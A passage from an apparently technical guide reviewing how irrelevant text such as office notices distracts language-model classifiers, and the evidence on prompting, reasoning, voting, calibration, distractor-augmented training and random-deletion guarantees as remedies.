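| Way of solving | No irrelevant sentence | Plain prompt | With the instruction | With a distractor in the worked example | Majority of 20 |
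|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| Splitting into smaller problems | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 93.4% |
| Writing a short program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 74.6% |

The instruction and the worked example each recovered 2 to 8 points, and using both was only slightly better than using one. Neither noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary problems. On questions about football reports, which naturally contain irrelevant detail, the instruction added 1 to 3 points.

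The results are worse if a problem counts as solved only when the model answers every tested version correctly. With the step-by-step prompt, the model solved 6% of the 100 problems by this stricter count, 15% with the instruction and 30% with voting.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), which presents a successor to this test, objects that the original did not control the structure or complexity of the added sentences. The models in the original test are also long out of date, and the instruction to ignore irrelevant text has done worse on newer ones. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant sentences to medical exam questions. For example, they added "The patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers" to a question where "teardrop cells" was a wrong option. Telling three models with 8 billion parameters to ignore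 irrelevant text lowered their accuracy by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 points.

These distractors were much harder to ignore than an office notice. A larger model wrote up to eight candidates for each wrong option, and the researchers kept the one that most favoured a wrong answer. The instruction might therefore still help with milder text, but on an easier set of medical distractors it also changed accuracy by only about a point or less.

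Asking the models to identify irrelevant statements before reasoning step by step lowered accuracy by a further 1 to 6 points. Jiang and colleagues' filtering method also starts by identifying irrelevant statements, but it then removes them, which may be why it helped. The tasks and models also differ, so this is only a guess.

Lee and colleagues tested a prompt format designed for finding information in large collections of text. They conclude that prompting rarely helps, and their averages over eleven benchmarks support this. But on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, the format raised scores by 2 to 12 points in all nine combinations of model and distractor. Among their tasks, BBQ is one of the closest to classification, because the model picks from a short list. The smaller gains are weak evidence, because the starting score for what seems to be the same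 small Qwen model is 54% in one table and 91% in another.

### Marking the document and repeating the question

A prompt can also show where the document begins and ends, and ask the question after it:

> Label the review between the two markers.
> START OF REVIEW
> The kettle leaked on the first day. After a week it stopped heating. Meeting Room 4 is free on Thursday afternoon.
> END OF REVIEW
> Is the review positive, negative or neutral?

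The notice is inside the markers, so the markers give the model no reason to discount it. They should help more when the irrelevant text is outside the document, for example in an earlier message or another review in the same request. There seems to be no published test of whether markers reduce flips.

Related evidence suggests that markers are unreliable. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as translating a text that looked like an instruction. Leading models often failed to do what the user wanted, even when the prompt explicitly distinguished the task from the text. In a lookup task described in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), separating entries with line breaks rather than spaces changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention to the correct entry.

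An ordinary marker works only to the extent that the model has already learned to follow it, but developers can also train a model to follow markers. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training examples with up to three competing instructions and three irrelevant blocks of data, in which one special block specifies what the model should use.

Naming the subject in the prompt may help more than marking the text. The question "What does the customer think of the kettle?" excludes praise for a printer repair, but "What is the sentiment of this text?" does not. In *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, giving Llama only selected sentences did not improve its labels for the impact of invasive species. The researchers suggest that Llama could ignore other species without this selection because the prompt named the right one. They didn't test a prompt without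 the name, and they also suspect that the shorter texts pushed Llama towards more severe categories.

#### Why repetition might help

A generative model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If the question comes last, the model processes the whole review without the question. Repeating the entire prompt puts a second copy of the review after the question, so the model can use the question when it processes that copy.

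*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in only 5 of 28 tests and significantly lowered it in one. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, which may make a second copy unnecessary.

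*Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller test on Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised average accuracy by 3.1 points when the prompt required a direct answer and by 0.7 points with the default prompts.

In those tests the question was usually the whole input, whereas the shop's prompt has a review followed by a question. Leviathan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating only the question part of a prompt brought no gain, so the shop would have to repeat the review too. That would also repeat the notice, and because none of these experiments added distractors, the effect on flips is unknown.

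Lee and colleagues recommend putting the question at the end of the prompt, because accuracy fell most when an unrelated chat history came after it.

### Reasoning before the answer

The shop could also write, "Please think step by step and provide one label." The model might then generate an explanation that two sentences are complaints about a kettle and the rest are about a meeting room, before outputting "negative".

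Zhang and colleagues tested similar wording on GPT-4.1, using their long passages of invented words. The usual prompt already asked for a brief explanation, so the table compares a little reasoning with more reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Instability, brief → step by step | Worst-tail degradation, brief → step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
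| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

The average MMLU-Pro answer grew from 304 to 503 tokens. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, probably because reasoning can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall. When a model labels a review, it can reread the evidence in the text, so reasoning might help more there, but nobody seems to have measured this.

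Most of the benefit came from low reasoning effort. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, going from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures, although low effort used only about 130 reasoning tokens per question. Going from medium to high effort didn't lower worst-tail degradation for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's new calculation errors had largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

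#### Reasoning models that still lose accuracy

Lee and colleagues report much larger losses for models that already reason at length. They tested seven such models, at high effort where they could set it, on 2,766 questions from eleven benchmarks. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories, or text that a model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores on BBQ:

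| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chats | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 33.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

In Lee and colleagues' results, Gemini's score fell to 60.5% with look-alike text and fell by 4 to 10 points with random text, but they cite the 60.5% as an effect of random distractors.

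The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning in the same model, while Lee and colleagues kept it high and changed the distractor. A distractor can lower a model's accuracy at high reasoning effort even if the model would do worse with less reasoning. Both studies added long text, but one used invented words and the other used look-alike text, and only the look-alike text can suggest a wrong answer.

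Lee and colleagues also calculate their headline average differently, using the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a lot of weight. Their largest reported fall, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, depends heavily on one benchmark where the score dropped from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, the fall would be 45%.

Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, so their results can be roughly compared, although their scoring methods differ. Invented words lowered the model's score by 2.1 points at low reasoning effort, and random documents lowered it by 2.9 points at high effort. Random chats lowered it by 12.3 points. The results are close for the two most similar distractors, invented words and random documents.

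Lee and colleagues also argue that extra reasoning can lower accuracy. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models reasoned for longer and got fewer answers right. But similarity could have caused both changes, so this isn't evidence that stopping the reasoning sooner would help. Distractors don't always lengthen reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b at high effort used about 20% fewer reasoning tokens after the invented words.

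#### Recognising a distractor and still using it

The medical questions of Hong and colleagues show a further limit. The table gives accuracy without and with their hard distractors.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4% → 33.7% | 70.2% → 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.7% → 40.7% | 67.7% → 47.7% |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% → 37.7% | 72.7% → 48.5% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in both conditions, but the distractors still lowered it by almost as many points as before. One of Llama's answers described the parrot as a red herring and then used it as a clue. Qwen3-8B lost less accuracy in its built-in thinking mode, 20.5 points instead of 29.7.

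Hong and colleagues had more success by intervening in the model's computation. Their method, EXCISE, blocks attention to each sentence in turn and finds the one that most supports the current answer. That sentence could be the decisive evidence, so the method also compares the model's internal representations of the sentence and the remaining text. It keeps the sentence blocked only if it stands out as a poor fit. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on questions with hard distractors and fell by about 2 points on the same questions without them.

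Unlike the attention masks described earlier, this method works without anyone pointing out the irrelevant text. However, it requires access to the model's internals and took about 20 times as long as a direct answer. It also blocks only one sentence, while the office notice has two.

### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Voting was the strongest defence in the tests by Shi and colleagues. With step-by-step prompts, at least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence usually caused errors in only some of the attempts.

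Suppose that the shop asks for a label 15 times and that the model only ever answers "negative" or "neutral". If the samples are independent, the chance that "negative" wins the vote depends on its chance in a single sample:

| Chance of "negative" in one sample | Chance that "negative" wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.6% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 21% |

All 15 requests contain the same notice, so voting doesn't average out its effect. Voting removes random variation in the answers but doesn't change which label the model is most likely to give. If the notice lowers the chance of the correct label from 80% to 70%, voting hides most of the drop. If it lowers the chance to 40%, the vote is less likely to be correct than a single answer.

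If the model doesn't reason first, the shop therefore gains little from voting compared with reading the label probabilities once, because a large enough vote returns the most probable label. Voting can help more when the model reasons first, because different attempts may handle the distractor differently.

Even then, some distractors mislead nearly every attempt. In the BBQ results above, a question counts as solved if at least one of the sampled answers is right (eight samples, by the stated rules). DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33.7% with look-alike text, so for about two thirds of the questions, no sampled answer was correct and voting could not have helped.

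### Testing a label with deliberate distractors

Repeated samples are also a poor guide to confidence, because a model can give the same wrong label 15 times. CaliDist, Jawad and Caragea's method, instead adds the misleading statements mentioned earlier, one for each label the model did not choose. For a kettle review labelled "negative", the statements could be "Wikipedia claims the answer is neutral" and "Wikipedia claims the answer is positive". Other versions ask whether the answer could be another label, or put a misleading sentence into the text.

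Suppose that the model first answers "negative" with confidence 0.80. After the first statement it switches to "neutral" with confidence 0.60, and after the second it stays with "negative" at 0.70. CaliDist then calculates:

1. Prediction instability, *μ*, adds up the confidence of the changed answers and divides by the number of statements: 0.60 / 2 = 0.30.
2. Confidence instability, *δ*, is the gap between the original confidence and the average afterwards: 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15.
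3. The raw reliability score is (1 − *μ*) / *δ* = 0.70 / 0.15 ≈ 4.7. The method rescales it to a value *λ* between 0 and 10.
4. The adjusted confidence is

original confidence × 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*λ* − *α*)))

The constants *α* and *β* come from 200 labelled examples of the task. If *λ* is 3, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, the multiplier is 0.73 and the confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.58. The label stays "negative". The multiplier is always below 1, so the method can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence.

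Jawad and Caragea measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table shows the averages over seven tasks, in percentage points. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that divides all the model's scores by one fitted number.

| Model | Original confidence | Agreement among 15 samples | Temperature scaling | CaliDist, with "Wikipedia claims" statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
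| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.2 | 18.7 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 26.1 | 24.1 | 3.8 |

Temperature scaling is the fairer comparison, since it also learns from labelled examples. CaliDist needs two extra requests for three labels and nine for ten labels. It reduced the error in GPT-4o mini's token probabilities from 20.6 to 3.6 points over three tasks, but it didn't improve the confidence written in the model's answers, where the error was 11.9 before and 12.2 after. It is therefore much less useful with services that don't provide token probabilities.

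A weakness of the reliability formula is that it can rate a label that flips both times as more reliable than one that never changes. If both statements flip a label and the new answers have confidences of 0.80 and 0.78, then *μ* is 0.79, *δ* is 0.01, and the raw score is 21. A review whose label never changes, but whose confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70, scores 10.

CaliDist could help the shop decide which reviews a person should check, but it can't correct a flipped label. If the office notice is already in the review, the first label may be wrong before the test begins. A model might also be unaffected by false claims about the answer but still react to neutral text. Jawad and Caragea say the test could use any change to the prompt that produces a measurable reaction, which would include office notices, but they did not test neutral text.

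## Training classifiers to ignore irrelevant text

Filters and prompts leave the classifier itself unchanged. If the shop can train its own model, it can also teach the model that office notices don't affect the label. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Collect documents that people have already labelled.
2. Copy some of them and insert a distractor into each copy at a random position.
3. Give each copy the same label as its original.
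4. Train the classifier on the originals and the copies together.

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct labels, and the model will use any pattern that helps. In these copies, the notice appears with every label and in every position, so it doesn't help predict the label. The originals stay in the training set because the model still has to handle clean text.

Training a classifier on text with added irrelevant sentences can fail if those sentences follow a pattern. If they always come last, the model can learn to ignore the end of every document. If they appear mostly with one label, it can learn to treat them as evidence for that label.

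### Distractors that always come last

An early example comes from reading comprehension, where a model gets a question and a Wikipedia paragraph and has to pick out the words that answer the question. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) trained one of the best models of the time, which was older than BERT, on data in which 20% of the examples contained a distractor. Each distractor was a sentence that resembled the question but gave a false answer to a slightly different one.

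The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the chosen words overlap with the correct answer, out of 100.

| Distractors in training | No distractor in the test | Distractor last | Distractor first | Distractor at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| Always last, fixed set of false answers | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Random place, varied false answers | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 |

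The fixed recipe lost most of its gain when the distractor moved from the end to the start. A test with distractors only at the end would have made the problem look nearly solved.

Wang and Bansal then varied only the position of the distractors. A model trained with distractors always at the start scored 79.8 when they came first and 60.2 when they came last. Changing the false answers had a smaller effect. A model trained with a fixed set of them, such as "Chicago" for every false place name, scored about 4 points lower when tested with a new set.

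The shop could easily repeat this mistake, because email footers come at the end. A classifier that learns to skip the last lines will handle footers well but miss a remark such as "It lied" when a customer closes with it.

Varied training lowered the score on ordinary paragraphs by about 1 point. Most of that loss disappeared when Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about which words in the question and the paragraph were synonyms or opposites.

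### Distractors that come with one label

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, built a sentiment task called BiasedSST to show how a classifier can learn to treat a meaningless word as evidence of sentiment. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film-review sentences and 5% of the positive ones. For example, "I hated this movie" became "so , I hated this movie".

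A classifier could ignore the review and answer "negative" if the text starts with "so" and "positive" otherwise. This rule is right 95% of the time on data with the same imbalance, but it is always wrong on positive reviews that start with "so" and negative reviews that don't.

Ordinary training produced almost exactly this result. Average accuracy was 95.1%, but accuracy was 2.2% on the worst of the four combinations of label and presence or absence of "so". The classifier was a small network of an older type than the transformer and was trained only on this task, so a large language model might rely less on the word, though training would reward using it just as much.

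If the reviews containing "so" are marked, training can concentrate on whichever combination currently has the most errors. This raised accuracy on the worst combination to 67.7% but lowered the average to 77.9%. Michel and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need the marks, in which a second model learns which kinds of review the classifier handles badly and gives them more weight. With this method, accuracy reached 35.0% on the worst combination and averaged 84.2%. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a later method that was as accurate on the worst combination as training with known groups.

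Developers usually set aside some labelled data and stop training when average accuracy on it is highest, but this check can miss a classifier's reliance on irrelevant text. In BiasedSST, the set-aside data had the same imbalance as the training data. When Michel and colleagues used average accuracy to choose the stopping point for their own method, the selected model got every review wrong in the worst combination of label and irrelevant text. When they chose by accuracy on the worst combination instead, that accuracy was 51%.

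The shop chooses which reviews to insert notices into, so it can easily avoid adding them to one label more often than another. This imbalance is harder to avoid in its real emails. If one large customer complains often and always uses the same legal notice, that notice predicts complaints in the shop's data. The shop can count how often each common footer occurs with each label, then add copies of emails with the rarer combinations.

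### Training Laya on long documents

Khan and T used a version of the basic recipe for Laya. They trained the long-document version on the same texts as the short-row version, plus 761 long copies made by placing some of those texts at random positions within 100 to 900 words of office boilerplate. They also raised the training limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens.

The test boilerplate used different sentences from the training boilerplate, and the other kinds of added text did not appear in the training copies. No text was truncated. The table shows accuracy with 800 added tokens, then the average gain across the three lengths tested, with its 95% interval.

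| Added text | Short-row version | Long-document version | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office boilerplate | 55% | 76% | +19.2 (15.2 to 23.7) |
| Encyclopedic sentences | 62% | 80% | +13.2 (9.9 to 16.6) |
| Neutral texts, same task | 53% | 73% | +18.2 (9.8 to 27.6) |
| Texts from other tasks | 44% | 44% | −2.0 (−5.8 to 1.3) |

The gain with encyclopedic sentences shows that the model learned to do more than recognise office notices. But training did not measurably help with texts from other tasks, which were already the most harmful kind of unrelated text. The change there, −2.0 points, is within noise.

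The model may have learned to give little weight to bland text, which would explain the results in all four rows. In its training copies, the evidence was the only passage that described a problem or expressed an opinion, so the model never had to decide which such passage the question was about. Khan and T did not test this explanation or try the obvious remedy of inserting texts from other tasks during training. Training on unrelated sentences can protect against more misleading ones, as it did for one of the rationale models.

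On the short texts alone, the long-document version scored 94%, almost as high as the short-row version's 95%. Its high-confidence labels were also more reliable in documents with boilerplate. When the evidence was visible, 18% of its labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 48% for the short-row version. With texts from other tasks, however, its average confidence was still 0.89, although only 44% of its labels were correct.

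The improvement also faded in documents longer than those in training. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, accuracy averaged 74% when the evidence began 100 to 800 tokens into the document and 53% when it began after 1,000 or 1,500 tokens.

#### The missing control

The long-document version received about 27% more training examples than the short-row version. Khan and T did not train a third version with 761 additional *short* copies, which they would have needed to separate the effect of the boilerplate from the effect of the extra examples. The long-document version also had a higher token limit.

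Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the 19-point gain, because the additional copies contained no new evidence and accuracy on clean texts did not rise. But the control would have shown how much of the gain came from the boilerplate. The gain could be much smaller on a company's own mail, since the same generative model wrote both the training and test texts.

### Penalising changes in the score

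Training can also compare the two versions of a document directly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in a better order; and reward models, which rate a chat assistant's answers. They built these from a BERT-type encoder, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

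Let *s* be the score of the original text and *s*′ the score of the copy with an unrelated sentence. Besides its usual training target, the model gets a penalty whenever the unrelated sentence raises the score:

penalty = *w* × max(0, *s*′ − *s*)²

The weight *w* scales the penalty. If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is 0.09*w*, and if it falls to 1.5, there is no penalty.

The sentences came from web pages and Wikipedia, with separate sets for training and testing. Tamber and colleagues inserted the test sentences into relevant passages or good answers and counted how often this raised the score by any amount.

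| Model | Rises without the penalty | Rises after training with it | General quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 31.2% | 10.2% | 57.0 → 57.0 |
| Reranker | 21.1% | 0.2% | 61.5 → 61.9 |
| Reward model | 2.33% | 0.03% | 63.3 → 63.4 |

The penalty therefore worked on new sentences without lowering the models' performance on standard benchmarks. However, these results include tiny rises in score that change no decision and leave out large falls.

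The one-sided penalty makes sense for a search engine, where an irrelevant sentence makes a passage slightly worse. For the kettle review, changes in either direction matter, so the shop would need to penalize any change in the label probabilities, for example with the sum of (*p*′ − *p*)² over the three labels. It should also keep the ordinary training target, because the penalty would be zero for a classifier that gives every review the same probabilities.

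Training the reranker on other changes to the text often did not protect it against inserted sentences. Training on typing errors and rearranged words made it slightly more likely to raise its score after an unrelated sentence was inserted (23.0% of the time instead of 21.1%), and training on paraphrases made no difference. The reranker trained on inserted sentences was still easy to fool with word substitutions. Combining methods helped against most of the attacks, and unrelated sentences then raised the reranker's score only 0.3% of the time.

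As with Laya, the training examples largely determined which kinds of noise the model could handle. A classifier trained on messages with typing errors may still mislabel messages with email footers.

### Training on the hardest distractors

Huang and colleagues trained generative models on questions from their automated search for harmful distractors. They collected about 1,200 examples, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a question containing distracting text, and divided them into training and test sets. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the correct answer more likely, relative to the wrong one, than it was before training.

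| Model | Distracted questions correct before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 44.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 19.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 56.8% in the same comparison. Prompting had a much smaller effect than training. When Huang and colleagues told seven models to focus on the essential parts of the question, the changes in accuracy ranged from −1.3 to +2.6 points.

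The gains might come from new knowledge instead of better resistance to distraction. Huang and colleagues argue against this by noting that 82% of the questions Phi-3.5-mini originally got wrong stayed wrong after training. That figure presumably refers to questions without added text, where it would support their argument. It can't refer to the table's questions with distracting text. Phi got 80.5% of those wrong before training and 32% afterwards, so at most 40% of the ones it originally got wrong could have stayed wrong.

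The training and test questions came from the same search, so the models may have learned to recognise the style of writing it produces. A test with a different kind of distractor would be valuable, as Laya's results with texts from other tasks show. The table also doesn't show whether the training affected accuracy on ordinary questions. And because the search is designed to produce wrong answers, we can't tell much from the gains about how well the same training would work for labels and office notices.

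### How ordinary training affects instability

Most companies start with a model that someone else has trained. Its developers may have made it more or less sensitive to irrelevant text without meaning to.

Zhang and colleagues examined this with OLMo-3, an open model family whose developers released versions from many points in training. They repeated their MMLU test, which measures the probability of the correct option, on the 7-billion-parameter model after each of these stages:

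1. *Pretraining* on a very large amount of text. Instability and worst-tail degradation (the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions) gradually rose as the model became more accurate.
2. *Midtraining* on a more selective mixture. Both measures jumped at first, then settled at lower values while accuracy kept improving.
3. *Context extension*, which prepares the model for longer inputs.
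4. *Supervised fine-tuning* on example answers. Accuracy changed little, but instability rose substantially.
5. *DPO*. Accuracy improved, and both measures rose again.
6. *Reinforcement learning* on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Some of the early rise is unavoidable, because a model that only guesses gets few answers right, which leaves few correct answers that irrelevant text could change. The rise during supervised fine-tuning is more informative because accuracy hardly changed.

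Other model families show a similar pattern. The table compares base models with the versions that their developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Accuracy, base → instruction-tuned | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% → 73.8% | 3.7% → 6.3% | 13.7% → 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% → 78.5% | 6.7% → 8.4% | 24.5% → 40.7% |

Gemma's worst-tail degradation rose by 16 points, but its accuracy also rose by 20 points, so more correct answers could become wrong. Qwen's degradation rose less, but its rise is harder to explain this way. Instruction tuning may also push probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so that each time an answer changes, the probability moves further.

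These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Chu, who found that an irrelevant fact lowered average accuracy much less in an instruction-tuned Llama model than in its base version. The two studies used different models, distractors and measures, and average accuracy can change little even when a model does much worse on a few questions.

The training data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo-3 that started midtraining from the same point but used different data. The version trained mostly on mathematics and code had 43.1% accuracy and 16.1% worst-tail degradation. The version trained on a larger share of general text and question answering had 44.9% accuracy and 20.0% degradation. The version trained on the final mixture, which balanced both kinds of data, had the highest accuracy (47.4%) and the highest worst-tail degradation (22.1%).

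All of these comparisons are observational, because each stage changed the data, the training method and often the prompt format together, and no experiment varied one of them alone. The results don't prove that instruction tuning or question-answering data causes instability, but they are a reason for companies to repeat their distractor tests after every round of training. In Gemma, the changes on individual questions had a correlation of only 0.01 between the base and instruction-tuned versions, about as low as between unrelated models.

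### Guarantees by random deletion

None of these training methods can guarantee that a new notice won't flip a label. Random deletion can, for very short insertions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues developed this kind of guarantee in *RS-Del* (2023), with the detection of malicious software as their main test. Applied to a text classifier, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the document and delete each word in each copy with probability *q*, independently of the others.
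2. Classify every thinned copy.
3. Output the label that most copies receive.

Suppose that a share *p* of the thinned copies of an email get the label "negative", and that someone then inserts *k* words. In a share *q*ᵏ of the new copies, deletion removes every inserted word. What remains is a random thinning of the original email, so a share *p* of these copies still get "negative". In the worst case, none of the other copies do. "Negative" therefore keeps its majority if

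*q*ᵏ × *p* > 1/2

With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.95, six inserted words give 0.9⁶ × 0.95 ≈ 0.505, which is above 0.5, so the label cannot change. This guarantee holds for any six words in any positions, even if nobody knows which words were inserted. Seven inserted words give about 0.454, which is too low to guarantee the label.

Longer insertions require more deletion. The table shows the trade-off for an email of 200 words when 95% of the copies agree.

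| Chance of deleting each word | Words left, on average | Longest insertion covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | none |
| 80% | 40 | 2 words |
| 90% | 20 | 6 words |
| 95% | 10 | 12 words |
| 99% | 2 | 63 words |

The last row is unrealistic because few classifiers could correctly label 95% of copies that contain about two words each. Even for the middle rows, the classifier would need training on thinned texts, and it would probably still be less accurate than one that reads the whole email.

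The kettle review has 13 words and the office notice has 14. For the guarantee to cover the notice, the shop would have to delete more than 95% of the words, and over half of the copies of the review would then be blank. The majority label would be whatever the classifier gives to blank text. In general, the guarantee can't cover an insertion that is as long as the document unless the correct label is also the one the classifier gives to blank text.

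The shop also usually has only the version with the notice attached, but the same reasoning applies to removing words. Removing any *k* words cannot change the label if more than 1 − *q*ᵏ/2 of the copies of the *received* text get that label. For the notice and *q* = 0.9, this threshold is about 89%. However, 25% of the copies would contain none of the review's words, so the classifier could reach the threshold only by labeling many fragments of the notice "negative".

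The method also takes a lot of computation. The shop has to estimate *p* from a sample, and if 950 of 1,000 copies agree, it can be 95% confident only that *p* is at least about 0.94. At *q* = 0.9, this lowers the number of inserted words covered from six to five. With 1,000 copies per email, a million emails would need a billion runs of the classifier, although thinned copies are short and take little computation to process.

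The guarantee applies to relevant words as well as irrelevant ones. If no five added words can change a label, then adding "It lied." to a review that quotes the promises on the box can't change the review's label, even though it should. The worst-case bound is also much stricter than the shop needs for ordinary notices, so in practice a classifier may withstand notices far longer than the formula covers.
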